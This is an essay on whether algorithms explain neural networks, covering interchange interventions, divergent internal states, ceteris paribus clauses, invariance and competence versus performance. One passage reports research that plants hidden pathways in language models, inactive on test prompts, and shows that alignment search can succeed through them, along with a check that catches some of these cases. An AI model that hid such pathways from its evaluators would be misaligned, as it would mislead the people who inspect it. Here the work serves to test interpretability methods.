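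This success shows that a better dictionary exists for the new text, not that the old explanation was right. The method leaves each feature's activation unchanged but changes what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Lim and colleagues warn that a feature's meaning and effects may differ as a result.

Stand-ins can also react strongly to small changes in wording. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer, the overlap was equivalent to about 8 or 9 shared features for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder and about 15 for Gemma 2 2B's. They point out that an attack demonstrates only one bad input, so another could reduce the overlap further.

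But the features can change because the network's own computation changed, and then a faithful stand-in should change too. Ladner and Althoff found that 21% of the single-word changes also altered the underlying model's next-word prediction. They retrained GPT-2's autoencoder and reduced the provable limit on its reconstruction error by about 90%, yet they could guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. They attribute this to the model's own fragility, which is plausible, though a guarantee can also be low because the proof method is cautious.

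Some researchers build stand-ins from programs instead of features. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes short programs whose attention patterns reach up to 99% average similarity with those of real heads. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) found that transformers that can handle longer inputs than they were trained on often implement simple programs. This gives some hope that a high-level algorithm will hold outside the tested domain, but each of these transformers learned a single artificial task.

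### Internal states that no input produces

An interchange intervention can take the network outside the tested domain even when both the base and source inputs are inside it. In the small network, copying H3 and H4 together avoids this, because it produces the state the network would reach if its first pair came from the base and its second pair from the source. But copying H3 alone can produce a state that no input can. If the base's second pair is 0 and 1 and the source's is 1 and 0, H3 and H4 both become 1, whereas at least one of them is zero on every input.

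Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent and argue that the harm they do depends on the claim under test. The later layers of the small network use only the sum of H3 and H4, which is now 2, as it would be for a pair that differs by 2. The state is therefore harmless when testing the claim that the network passes on a distance. But the alignment map assigns B2 = 1 whenever H3 and H4 are equal. If the first pair matches, the algorithm predicts C = 1, while Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which counts as C = 0. This mismatch is not evidence of how the network handles real inputs. Geiger and colleagues' translation excludes such states.

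Divergent states are common in practice. Grant and colleagues found them with three standard methods, including distributed alignment search. They also explain geometrically why they occur. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the disc. Mixing coordinates this way can produce points outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

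Divergence can also make a wrong account look right, because an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network puts an input in class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Natural class-A states activate the first or second unit, and natural class-B states activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B state should move it into class A. It does, but for one of the two class-B states the entire score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural state.

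When Grant and colleagues move this state to the nearest mixture of class-A states, the score drops to zero. This is a harsh test, however, because a state that lies between two natural states can behave unlike either of them. Here the nearest mixture is the exact average of the two class-A states, and it scores zero although both of those states score above zero.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. Liu and Chen then ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. One task was to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For the three pathway designs that push individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful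 swaps on this task worked mainly through the planted pathways. A high IIA would therefore have been no evidence about the models' normal mechanism.

A simple check on how unusual the swapped state looks wouldn't have caught this, because on the pronoun task the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen did better by holding neurons in later layers within the ranges seen on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. In GPT-2, they also penalised the search for producing unusual activity in later layers, which cut the share of successes that relied on these pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

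Planted pathways show that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen's check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. It caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes when planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. The check would therefore probably miss naturally occurring pathways of the second kind.

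*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter and accepts only interventions that produce states that occurred in training or that the model has been regularised to handle. This removes much of the doubt about divergent states but excludes many ablations that researchers use on existing models.

Liu and Chen found one suspicious case in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B. They made the search avoid the most prominent direction in the model's activations and the one that ordinary alignment search had found. On a subject-verb agreement task, the check flagged 49 of the 154 successful swaps. The flagged swaps may use natural hidden pathways, or later layers may have reacted to the check itself. Nobody planted a pathway in this model, so there is no known answer to compare them with.

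## What a ceteris paribus clause says and when it is empty

The domain restriction reading protects an algorithm by attaching a condition to it. For example, the small same-or-different network tests for equality as long as its inputs are 0s and 1s, so its error on (0,300,0,1) doesn't refute the claim. Philosophers call such a condition a ceteris paribus clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), the economist William Petty was probably the first to use the phrase in an English publication, in 1662. He wrote that if miners could get silver twice as easily as before, corn would cost twice as much silver, other things being equal.

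A ceteris paribus clause can make a generalisation more accurate, but it can also make it impossible to refute. Consider three claims about networks, each with its own clause:

- A network that adds two numbers, x1 and x2, doubles x1 when x1 equals x2.
- The networks trained on nested brackets look for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, at bracket depth ten or less.
- GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name that occurs only once, on normal inputs.

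### Hempel's provisos

Suppose someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves close together on long thin threads. Given the theory of magnetism, we expect them to turn until they form a straight line. But a strong magnetic field from elsewhere could make them hang parallel to each other, and a draught could also spoil the result. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, points out that the theory doesn't rule out such disturbances. Anyone who makes the prediction assumes there are none, usually without saying so.

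Hempel calls this assumption a proviso. It applies to one particular prediction and holds if only the factors already taken into account affect the outcome. Using all the information we have doesn't guarantee this, because an unknown factor can still spoil the prediction. Hempel thinks it unhelpful to call provisos ceteris paribus clauses, since that phrase doesn't specify which other things must be equal, or equal to what. He also denies that probabilities remove the need for provisos, because the theory of magnetism contains nothing about how often draughts occur. The equality algorithm likewise contains nothing about how often an input of 300 will turn up, which depends on the distribution a researcher chooses for the test.

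When a prediction fails, scientists can blame a violated proviso, and sometimes they are right. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and the discovery of Neptune confirmed this. Hempel contrasts this with a less clear case, a dispute over electric charge. Robert Millikan measured the charge on oil drops and concluded that charge comes in multiples of a smallest unit, but Felix Ehrenhaft found much smaller charges in similar experiments. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or a failing battery might be responsible. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still got deviant results, which nobody ever fully explained. Millikan's view prevailed because it succeeded in other applications and because other researchers could not generally reproduce Ehrenhaft's findings. Hempel warns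 that if scientists always blamed some unspecified proviso, their theories would lose all power to predict or explain.

Researchers haven't yet identified a disturbance that explains the name-completion circuit's failures in the way that Neptune explained the deviations in Uranus's orbit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that romantic contexts might be involved, but didn't test this. If researchers found parts of the model that become active in those contexts and used them to predict new failures, they would have good grounds for blaming a disturbance. They can't leave these failures unexplained, as physicists did with Ehrenhaft's results, because anyone can reproduce a failure by rerunning the model on the same sentence.

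Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, add a distinction that many readers of Hempel missed. Newton's law of gravitation can be true whether or not other forces act on a planet, and astronomers need a proviso about those forces only to derive an orbit from the law. But the claim that a metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature is false if someone is hammering on its ends, so it needs a clause to be true. Claims about a network's algorithm are usually like the one about the bar. For example, the equality algorithm directly predicts an answer for (0,300,0,1), and the network gives a different one.

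### Kinds of clause

"Ceteris paribus" has two meanings, which Gerhard Schurz distinguished in *Ceteris paribus laws* (2002). A comparative clause requires other factors to stay the same. "Other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" compares situations that differ only in alcohol and its effects. An exclusive clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. "Other things being equal, planets move in ellipses" is true only if no significant force besides the sun's gravity, even a constant one, acts on the planet.

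*Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (Schurz, 2014) distinguishes the two kinds of law logically. A comparative law must hold for all values of the other factors, while a law that holds when other things are "right" needs to hold only for some values, which is a much easier requirement to meet.

Researchers can test a comparative claim without knowing what the other factors are. They randomly divide people into two groups and change one thing for one group, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. An interchange intervention has a comparative clause built in, because it replaces one part of the network's state and keeps the base input. The clauses in the three claims about networks are exclusive, meaning that each rules out certain inputs.

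An exclusive clause is definite if it specifies the conditions it requires. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, attribute such clauses to laziness, since the speaker could have stated the conditions instead. An indefinite clause excludes all disturbances without specifying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that birds can fly, other things being equal. We can exclude birds with broken wings, but no list of exceptions would be complete.

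A list of exceptions sometimes looks endless only because it uses the wrong vocabulary. The philosopher Marc Lange argued that a full statement of the law of thermal expansion would have to exclude hammering, rigid casings around the bar and so on. Earman and colleagues reply that physicists can cover all these cases by requiring that there are no external stresses at the bar's boundary. In Hempel's example, to predict the motion of two stars from gravity alone, we must exclude electric and magnetic forces, friction, and even the influence of angels and devils. We can exclude them all by stating that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other.

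The small network's errors are similar. It gets (0,300,0,1), (7,8,0,500) and (1000,0,3,4) wrong, and nobody could finish this list. But the rule that one distance is more than 199 times the other covers all of its errors. Researchers with an untidy list of failures should look for better terms to describe them before deciding that the clause is indefinite.

| Clause | Is it definite? | Can someone apply it before seeing a failure? |
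|---|---|---|
| "when x1 equals x2" | Yes | Yes, by comparing the two numbers |
| "at bracket depth ten or less" | Yes | Yes, by counting open brackets |
| "on normal inputs", undefined | No | No |
| "on normal inputs", meaning those where network and algorithm agree | Only in form | No, and the claim cannot be false |
| "on most inputs drawn like the training data" | Yes | Yes for a sample, but not for a single input |

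A claim can have a definite clause and still be false. The four-dimensional stand-in for the bracket network often failed on new structures within depth ten, so a claim that it was faithful "at bracket depth ten or less" would have been false. Researchers could discover this because the clause specifies which inputs the claim covers.

### The emptiness objection

Lange described the difficulty as a dilemma. For example, the economic claim that a product's price rises when demand rises and supply stays constant is false without a ceteris paribus clause, because a natural disaster or an outbreak of mass irrationality can keep the price from rising. If we add "so long as nothing interferes", then, as Earman and Roberts put it, the claim may mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

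Stephen Schiffer raised the same problem for everyday psychology. "If a person wants something, she'll take steps to get it" has obvious exceptions, such as a stronger desire for something else. Other exceptions probably come from physical conditions in the body that don't correspond to any recognisable state of mind, so a psychologist could not list them in psychological terms.

The general form of the claim is "all Fs are Gs unless something interferes". It has content only if we can identify interference without first checking whether the F is a G. If "interference" just means whatever stops an F from being a G, the claim becomes "all Fs are Gs except those that are not", which is true of any F and any G. Suppose someone proposes that, on normal inputs, the small network always answers "same". This algorithm is correct for eight of the sixteen inputs made of 0s and 1s. If we call the other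 eight abnormal just because the algorithm fails on them, the claim is true but uninformative.

Earman and colleagues consider it decisive that such claims are untestable. Their argument has four steps:

1. To test a claim, we have to derive a prediction from it, perhaps with the help of other assumptions.
2. "All Fs are Gs, ceteris paribus" and "this is an F" do not imply that this is a G, because something may be interfering. They don't even give us a probability, because we have no estimate of how often interference occurs.
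3. We could also assume that nothing is interfering in this case. If we can check that assumption, we can write it into the claim and remove the clause. If we can't, the prediction depends on something untestable.
4. The claim is therefore either an ordinary claim in abbreviated form or one that nobody can test.

Earman and colleagues accept that sciences other than physics make discoveries. When an oncologist says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, the statement rests on findings such as that smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, and that compounds from tobacco smoke make cells cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. Scientists can test these findings, and Earman and colleagues think that a further ceteris paribus law would add nothing to them. We can treat "the algorithm describes the model on normal inputs" in the same way, by replacing it with an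 IIA score, the distribution it was measured on and a list of known failures.

Lange answers that scientists in the same field share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance, even if they can't write all of it down. They also leave out disturbances too rare to matter for their purposes. For example, economists needn't mention a comet that destroys all life on Earth, even though it would affect prices. Lange contrasts this with someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and then, after each failure, adds an exception for that track or for sunny Tuesdays in March.

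Earman and Roberts still worry that a whole field could quietly change its view of what counts as interference as new data come in. The only protection they see is to state what a claim means before testing it. This worry is more serious for neural networks than for economics. Researchers already disagree about which changes should matter to the name-completion circuit, as illustrated by its very different scores with matched and free pairing. Rarity is also a weaker excuse for exceptions in neural networks, because anyone can deliberately search for an adversarial input, whereas a comet that disrupts a market is outside anyone's control.

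We can give "normal" some content by making it statistical. On Schurz's account, "birds can normally fly" implies that most birds can fly, which we can check. Schurz expects such claims to hold for living things because living things that were not in their normal states most of the time would not have survived. Training gives a similar but weaker reason to expect a network to answer correctly on most inputs like its training data. But training favours correct answers, and several algorithms may produce them.

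Some exceptions don't involve any disturbance. Fenton-Glynn argues that philosophers have wrongly treated all laws with exceptions as ceteris paribus laws. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, can fail because of a very unlikely arrangement of particles, without any outside interference. If an algorithm's failures are scattered over its inputs in a similar way, a percentage describes them better than a clause about disturbances.

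### Explaining each exception

Jerry Fodor defended ceteris paribus laws in psychology and the other special sciences (those other than fundamental physics). He argued that a special science often lacks the vocabulary to explain its own exceptions, but that a lower-level science such as neurology may be able to. Trained networks fit this description well. The equality algorithm has only the categories "equal" and "different", which aren't enough to describe what goes wrong at 300, but the weights explain it completely.

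Fodor turned this idea into a definition. For a law that connects a condition A to a result B, a realizer is a particular lower-level state in which A holds. A completer is a further condition that, together with the realizer, guarantees B, although neither does so alone. On the simplest version of the account, the ceteris paribus law is true if every realizer of A has a completer.

This is too easy to satisfy. In the adding network, the claim that the output is twice x1, ceteris paribus, counts as true. If x1 is 3, the condition that x2 is 3 is a completer, because the output is then 6, and every other value of x1 has a completer too. The claim that the output is ten times x1, ceteris paribus, counts as true for the same reason. If x1 is 3, the completer is that x2 is 27. Woodward found the same fault using charged particles. On the accounts of Fodor and several others, it is a ceteris paribus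 law that all charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared, whatever number we choose for *n*.

The simple version can also be too strict. Schiffer objected that a mental state may have very many realizers, and that they are unlikely to all have completers. Fodor agreed, and allowed a realizer to lack a completer in one law if it has completers in many other laws about the same state. But Mott pointed out that this would make it a law that thirsty people eat salt, because the physical states that realize thirst may have no completers for eating salt but have plenty for other laws about thirst.

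Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey took a different approach in 1995. They compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Whoever asserts the law promises to explain each exception when it turns up, and the cheque is worthless if they can't. In the summary by Earman and Roberts, "all Fs are Gs, ceteris paribus" is true and not empty if it meets three conditions:

- F and G are properties of a kind that can appear in laws.
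- Every F either is a G or fails to be one because of an independent factor. To count as independent, the factor must also explain something else, which is neither a logical consequence nor an effect of the failure.
- In at least one case, the law explains why something is a G, or an independent factor explains why it isn't.

The second condition excludes invented excuses. Citing Neptune passes because its existence explains more than the path of Uranus. But many absurd laws pass too. Earman and Roberts give the example "all spherical bodies conduct electricity, ceteris paribus". A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but the law passes because the ball's molecular structure explains both this and some of its thermal properties. Earman and colleagues add that a law saying white substances are safe to eat, ceteris paribus, would pass, since there is a good chemical explanation for each poisonous exception.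 Schurz's example of a law that passes is that if you look to the right, you will see a kangaroo.

The common fault is that F can have nothing to do with G. We could require F to be relevant to G, but Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can say what relevance means here without relying on the idea of a law.

Trained networks make the condition even easier to meet. Suppose we claim that the small network answers "same" whenever A1 is 1. This is true for only four of the eight relevant inputs of 0s and 1s. For each of the other four, the activations in the first hidden layer explain the answer. They also explain the activations in the second layer, so the explanation is independent and the claim meets the condition. Schurz proved that Pietroski and Rey's account requires little more than an independently identifiable, deterministic cause for each outcome. Every output of a network with fixed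 weights has such a cause.

Explanations of exceptions are therefore useful only if they do more than trace the computation on one input. In the bracket networks, the internal signal for odd and even depths explains a whole class of errors, and we could use it to predict errors on new sentences. For "when x1 equals x2", every exception occurs because the network adds x2. This explanation is independent and completely general, but it also describes a rival algorithm to doubling.

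### Invariance instead of a clause

Woodward (2002), in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, judges the main analyses of these clauses complete failures and proposes to replace them. He asks under which changes a generalisation continues to hold, rather than what a clause excludes, and calls the generalisation invariant under those changes. The changes must be interventions, meaning that something from outside changes one variable and affects other variables only through it.

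In Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's account, a generalisation that gives Y as a function of X is minimally invariant if it holds for at least two values of X that interventions could bring about. A gas law that holds at 30°C and 40°C meets this minimum. Invariance comes in degrees, so the law is more invariant if it also holds at other temperatures. Woodward notes that a generalisation can be invariant within a domain despite exceptions outside it. The domain restriction reading can therefore use invariance within a domain instead of an open-ended clause.

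The adding network's output is 4 when x1 and x2 are both 2, which is twice x1. If we change x1 to 3 and leave x2 alone, the output is 5 rather than 6. With x2 fixed at 2, no other value of x1 gives an output of twice x1. The doubling claim is therefore not even minimally invariant, although it is correct on every input that satisfies its clause. We would never notice this if we kept x1 equal to x2, because we would always change both numbers together.

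The bracket claim does much better because it holds under many separate changes, and we know roughly where it begins to fail. Within depth ten, we can change the type of an opening bracket, or insert a matched pair after it, and the network almost always gives the closing bracket that the algorithm predicts. Testing the algorithm's intermediate steps would also require interventions inside the network. We can't apply the test to "on normal inputs" until someone replaces that phrase with a specified range of changes.

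Woodward and Hitchcock also distinguish the variables in a generalisation from background variables, which the generalisation doesn't mention. Economists expect their theory of rational choice to hold when prices change, but not after brain surgery. Minimal invariance concerns only the variables in the generalisation. In the name-completion task, the names are among these variables, while the object that one person gives to another is in the background. A failure when the object is "kiss" therefore counts less against the algorithm than a failure when the names change would, but it still shows that the algorithm depends on its background conditions.

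Lange objects that two values are too few to separate laws from accidents. If so, the width of the range matters. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward argue that an explanation is better, or deeper, if it continues to hold under a wider range of changes. On their account, Newton's explanation of the tides is deep, while "the car accelerated because Mary depressed the gas pedal" is shallow. Pressing the pedal does nothing if the tank is empty, and someone who knows only about the pedal can't explain why.

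By this standard, the small network's distance formula is a deeper explanation than the equality algorithm, because it also gives the right output for 300. But a full list of the network's weights covers every input, so if we judged only by how many inputs an explanation covers, we would always choose the list over any algorithm. Depth is therefore more useful for comparing two short algorithms than for deciding whether to use one at all.

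### Shielded arrangements

Nancy Cartwright's *Where do laws of nature come from?* traces regularities to "nomological machines". A nomological machine is a stable arrangement of parts with stable capacities that behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a suitable environment. The planetary system and an ordinary battery are two of her examples. She argues that the laws we write down hold only while such a machine is running successfully. These machines usually need a shield against outside influences, and a poorly shielded one produces only shaky regularities.

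A trained network has a fixed arrangement of parts, and its shield is whatever keeps unsuitable inputs out. Cartwright also holds that each part carries its capacities from one situation to another. The first hidden layer of the small network has the capacity to measure distance, and it does so whether the inputs are 1 or 300. Measuring distance amounts to testing for equality only when the shield limits the inputs to 0s and 1s.

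The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to accounts based on capacities, which is that we still have to say under what conditions a capacity shows itself, so we again face a choice between falsity and triviality. For example, "as long as the machine is shielded" can be just as empty as "as long as nothing interferes".

For a network, however, we can ask whether a programmer could write the ceteris paribus clause as a filter on the inputs. A filter for "at bracket depth ten or less" counts open brackets and rejects any sentence with more than ten open at once. The programmer can't write a filter for "on normal inputs" until someone defines "normal". The programmer could run both the network and the algorithm and reject every input on which they disagree, but then any algorithm would match the network on all the remaining inputs, even one that always answers "same".

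The clause "when x1 equals x2" is not empty, because one line of code can filter for inputs that satisfy it without using the network's output. Doubling is correct on every input that passes this filter. Any objection to the claim that the network doubles x1 must therefore rest on something other than emptiness.

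## The argument that failures outside the domain leave the explanation intact

The claim that the adding network doubles x1 has a definite clause, but it doesn't explain the network's output, because it fails as soon as x1 changes on its own. Anyone who defends an algorithm by restricting its domain therefore needs more than a clause with content. The full argument has four premises:

1. An explanation answers what-if questions over a stated range.
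2. Within that range, the algorithm answers them correctly, both for different inputs and for interventions inside the network.
3. We can state the range without listing the failures.
4. Failures beyond the range have causes of their own.

The conclusion is that failures outside the range do not count against the explanation. The first three premises support a modest version of this, in which the algorithm is meant to explain only what the network does within the range. Premise 4 supports the stronger view that the network has the algorithm and that something else interferes with its output outside the range.

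### A calculator that runs out of digits

Suppose a pocket calculator gives the correct sum whenever that sum has at most eight digits, but shows an error for 60,000,000 + 70,000,000. Does the error mean that the calculator isn't adding when it gets smaller sums right?

A calculator's construction can show whether it adds or looks up sums in a stored table, even though both methods could give the same answers. *Simulating a TI calculator with crazy 11-bit opcodes* describes a chip used in several calculators of the mid-1970s, and the chip's patent includes the complete program. The chip keeps numbers in registers of eleven decimal digits and adds them digit by digit. The program lines up the decimal points, adds, and only then runs a separate routine that tidies the result and deals with any overflow. All the instructions fit into 3,520 bits of memory, while a table of sums with up to eight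 digits would need entries for about 5 quadrillion pairs of numbers.

The chip therefore carries out the steps of addition, and overflow has separate causes, namely the length of the registers and the routine that runs afterwards. Some pocket calculators show the first eight digits of an oversized sum next to an error sign, so the addition itself evidently worked.

*Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963) describes two devices that do exactly the same calculations. Device F stores the rules of arithmetic but has only enough memory for some calculations, while device F* is designed for those calculations alone. If both get more memory, F can handle longer sums without further instruction, but F* needs a redesign. The chip is much closer to F. Longer registers would require new settings to select the extra digits, but the rule for adding two digits and carrying would stay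 the same.

A device that adds each column but never carries gets 23 + 45 right and gives 62 for 27 + 45. It is correct whenever no column adds up to ten or more, and we can check that condition without looking at its answers. Swapping column totals between two such sums never calls for a carry either, so the device meets the first three premises. But it fails premise 4, which the calculator meets, because its procedure has no step for carrying and more memory wouldn't add one.

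*How many multiplications can we do?* argues that neither people nor machines have arithmetical abilities that extend to infinitely many cases. The domain restriction reading is compatible with this, since "it adds up to eight digits" covers a finite number of sums. The claim that the calculator resembles F is stronger, because it concerns what the machine would do with more memory. The sums within range also don't determine which function the machine computes. If it dropped the ninth digit, both addition and addition modulo 100,000,000 would fit all of those sums, which is a small instance of what philosophers call the rule-following problem.

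### Competence and performance

Miller and Chomsky used arithmetic to make a point about language. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) calls a speaker's knowledge of a language "competence" and the use of language "performance". A grammar describes the competence of an ideal speaker, who is unaffected by memory limits, distractions and slips. For example, "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" follows the rules of English, but most people struggle to understand it. Chomsky attributes this to limited memory, and points out that no particular rule of grammar could exclude the difficult sentences. People can also work out such phrases with pencil and paper, as we would expect if they know the rules and lack only the memory.

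This explanation requires a grammar and a memory that can change independently. A trained network has fixed weights and doesn't get distracted. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects that the distinction between grammar and memory doesn't meaningfully apply to current language models, because there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how they handle nested sentences.

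Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, try to apply the distinction without assuming a human kind of mind. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they identify three kinds of cause that can keep a language model from showing it:

- **Extra demands in the task.** Researchers can ask a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The comparison often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to make an explicit judgement about grammar.
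- **Too little computation.** One experimental model refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars and needing larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.
- **Interference.** A network trained on modular addition (adding and keeping the remainder) had already formed a general circuit for the task, but answers it had memorised earlier still lowered its test score. Further training removed them.

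The model with adjustable rounds is a counterexample to the idea that extra time makes no difference, though only for networks that can use that time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds context length and tokenisation, the splitting of text into chunks, to the possible causes of failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses tokenisation to explain why models miscount the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks without direct access to the letters, so the failure has more to do with its input than with its reasoning.

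Researchers have also tried to measure competence separately. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared scores based on models' internal activations with scores based on their outputs. The internal scores were higher, and training the models to follow instructions improved their outputs without changing the internal scores much. But activations can carry information that a network never uses, so a high internal score may overstate what the network can do.

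Millière and Rathkopf decide whether a cause is separate by asking where in the system it lies. A failure counts as auxiliary if it comes from parts that don't contribute to success in normal circumstances. The calculator's overflow routine is such a part. Its registers are a less clear case because they take part in every successful sum, and for them Miller and Chomsky's question about extra memory is more useful.

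The small same-or-different network does badly on both tests. It gets (0,300,0,1) wrong because it compares the difference between the two distances with 0.99 times their sum. The same comparison produces every correct answer on 0s and 1s, with no interference from any other part. Changing the 0.99 changes the network's rule, whereas lengthening a calculator's register leaves its rule for adding alone. A defender could still treat 0.99 as a limit on precision, since raising it to 0.9999 fixes this input and errors then begin only when one distance is more than 19,999 times the other. But the analogy with a register also fails in the ideal case, because a network with a weight of exactly 1 would answer "same" to everything, while a calculator with unlimited registers could add any two numbers.

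Premise 4 is therefore doubtful for this network. The modest conclusion still holds, because the equality algorithm passes every check on 0s and 1s, but we can't also conclude that the network has a general ability to compute equality that something else interferes with.

### Stating the range

The modest conclusion depends on the other premises. An example from Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) supports premise 1. The ideal gas law explains why the pressure of a gas in a rigid container rose when someone heated it, because the law also gives the pressure at other temperatures and volumes. The law fails at extremely high pressures, where forces between molecules become important, but it still explains the gas's behavior at ordinary pressures. Similarly, physicists used Maxwell's equations to explain electromagnetic phenomena long before they could say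 where the equations break down.

One objection is that an explanation covering only some inputs leaves out what people want to know about a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that an explanation of a network should cover how it generalises to unseen data. They also define a faithful explanation relative to a particular distribution of data. These claims are consistent because unseen inputs can come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A narrow range makes an explanation less useful, but it doesn't make the explanation false.

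The domain in which an explanation holds can depend on more than inputs. *FlyHack* (2026) studied models of a fly's visual system whose connections follow those of real flies. The circuits that met the paper's criterion differed between trained models, and the paper recommends that claims about mechanisms specify the trained solution and the kind of intervention for which they hold.

One objection to premise 2 is that a network can match an algorithm's predicted answers for quite different reasons. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses BERT, which used several shortcuts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One was to accept any second sentence made up of words from the first. This shortcut wrongly treats "the lawyer paid the doctor" as implying "the doctor paid the lawyer", but a test with few such pairs would not expose it.

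The premise guards against this by requiring the right results from internal interventions too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require an explanation's intermediate steps, not just its outputs, to match the network's. But a method that searches for a circuit or an alignment map can pick up accidental features of its examples. Anani and colleagues cite work in which circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Defenders of an algorithm can address this by repeating the swaps on new examples from the stated range. If the swaps fail, premise 2 is false, and restricting the domain to that range doesn't help.

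Premise 3 is the easiest to violate without noticing. Researchers usually learn where an algorithm fails by testing it, and they may then define the domain as the inputs on which it worked. This makes premise 3 false, because the domain is defined by excluding the failures. It also makes premise 2 true by definition, which leaves the explanation empty. The cliques of successful swaps in BERT are defined this way, so they are not yet domains in the sense that premise 3 requires.

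Woodward replies that we can know a case lies within a domain without knowing exactly where the domain ends. For example, Mendel's law of segregation says that each gene in a pair has a 50% chance of entering a particular sperm or egg cell. A gene that causes taillessness in house mice violates this law. The law doesn't list such exceptions, and biologists often have to find them case by case.

Limiting an explanation to a domain differs from drawing the domain around the successes, because the limited explanation can still fail on new cases. Once some crosses show that a gene follows the law, biologists can use the law to predict further crosses with that gene, and those predictions can be wrong. Researchers can likewise use a network's known failures to arrive at a description of the domain, such as "no more than ten brackets open at once", then test the algorithm on new inputs that fit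 it. If the algorithm passes, it doesn't matter that failures suggested the description.

This argument doesn't work when nobody can describe in advance which inputs the algorithm fits, as is so far the case with the name-completion circuit. Researchers can then report how often the circuit succeeds on a given distribution, but they can't claim that it holds throughout a domain.

### When a network can be wrong

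Another reason to keep an algorithm despite some failures is that we may need it to say that a network has made a mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use this information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. In a version of the same-or-different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, B2 represents whether the two faces have the same expression. If someone sets B2 to 0 when both faces are smiling, B2 is wrong, and the final answer will also be wrong if B1 is right.

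Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm perfectly except on one pair of different faces. Given that pair, the network enters the state it normally reaches for matching faces and gives the wrong answer. Under the equality algorithm, it seems natural to say that the network misrepresented the faces as matching. A second algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network exactly. Under that algorithm, the network made no error, because the variable means "matching, or this particular pair".

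The network strictly implements the algorithm that includes the exception, on Geiger and colleagues' definition. They infer that misrepresentation "seems to depend" on being able to prefer a simpler but possibly less accurate algorithm to an exact one. If we always had to choose the exact one, we could never explain a wrong answer by saying that the network mistook one thing for another. This supports the domain restriction reading to the extent that an algorithm can remain the right explanation of a network that doesn't follow it everywhere.

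They suggest that the preference may be justified because the simpler algorithm leads to better predictions, or because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. Training corrects a network in this way, but only on the training examples and only while training lasts. If those examples included nothing like 300, training gives us little reason to call the small network's answer to an input of 300 an error by the network's own standards.

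Defenders of an algorithm can call a failure a mistake or say that it lies outside the domain, but they can't do both. A failure is a mistake only if the equality algorithm applies to the input and defines what the network should have done. If the input is outside the domain, the explanation doesn't cover it. On (0,300,0,1), the alignment map gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, both correct because both pairs differ. The small network goes wrong only when it combines these values, so its error doesn't come from misrepresenting either pair.

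### Sameness of faces and sameness of arrows

Geiger and colleagues are less forgiving when a system fails on a new version of the task. Suppose we explain a child's success with shapes and faces by saying that she uses the equality algorithm, which applies to any kind of object. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she only has to treat "up" and "down" as values of A3 and A4.

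If she fails, they conclude that the original test did not probe the relevant competence. B2 then represents, at best, "sameness within some limited domain". We can still explain her success with faces, and the domain is easy to state in advance. But we thought we had explained how she recognises sameness, and under this restriction we have explained only how she recognises matching expressions.

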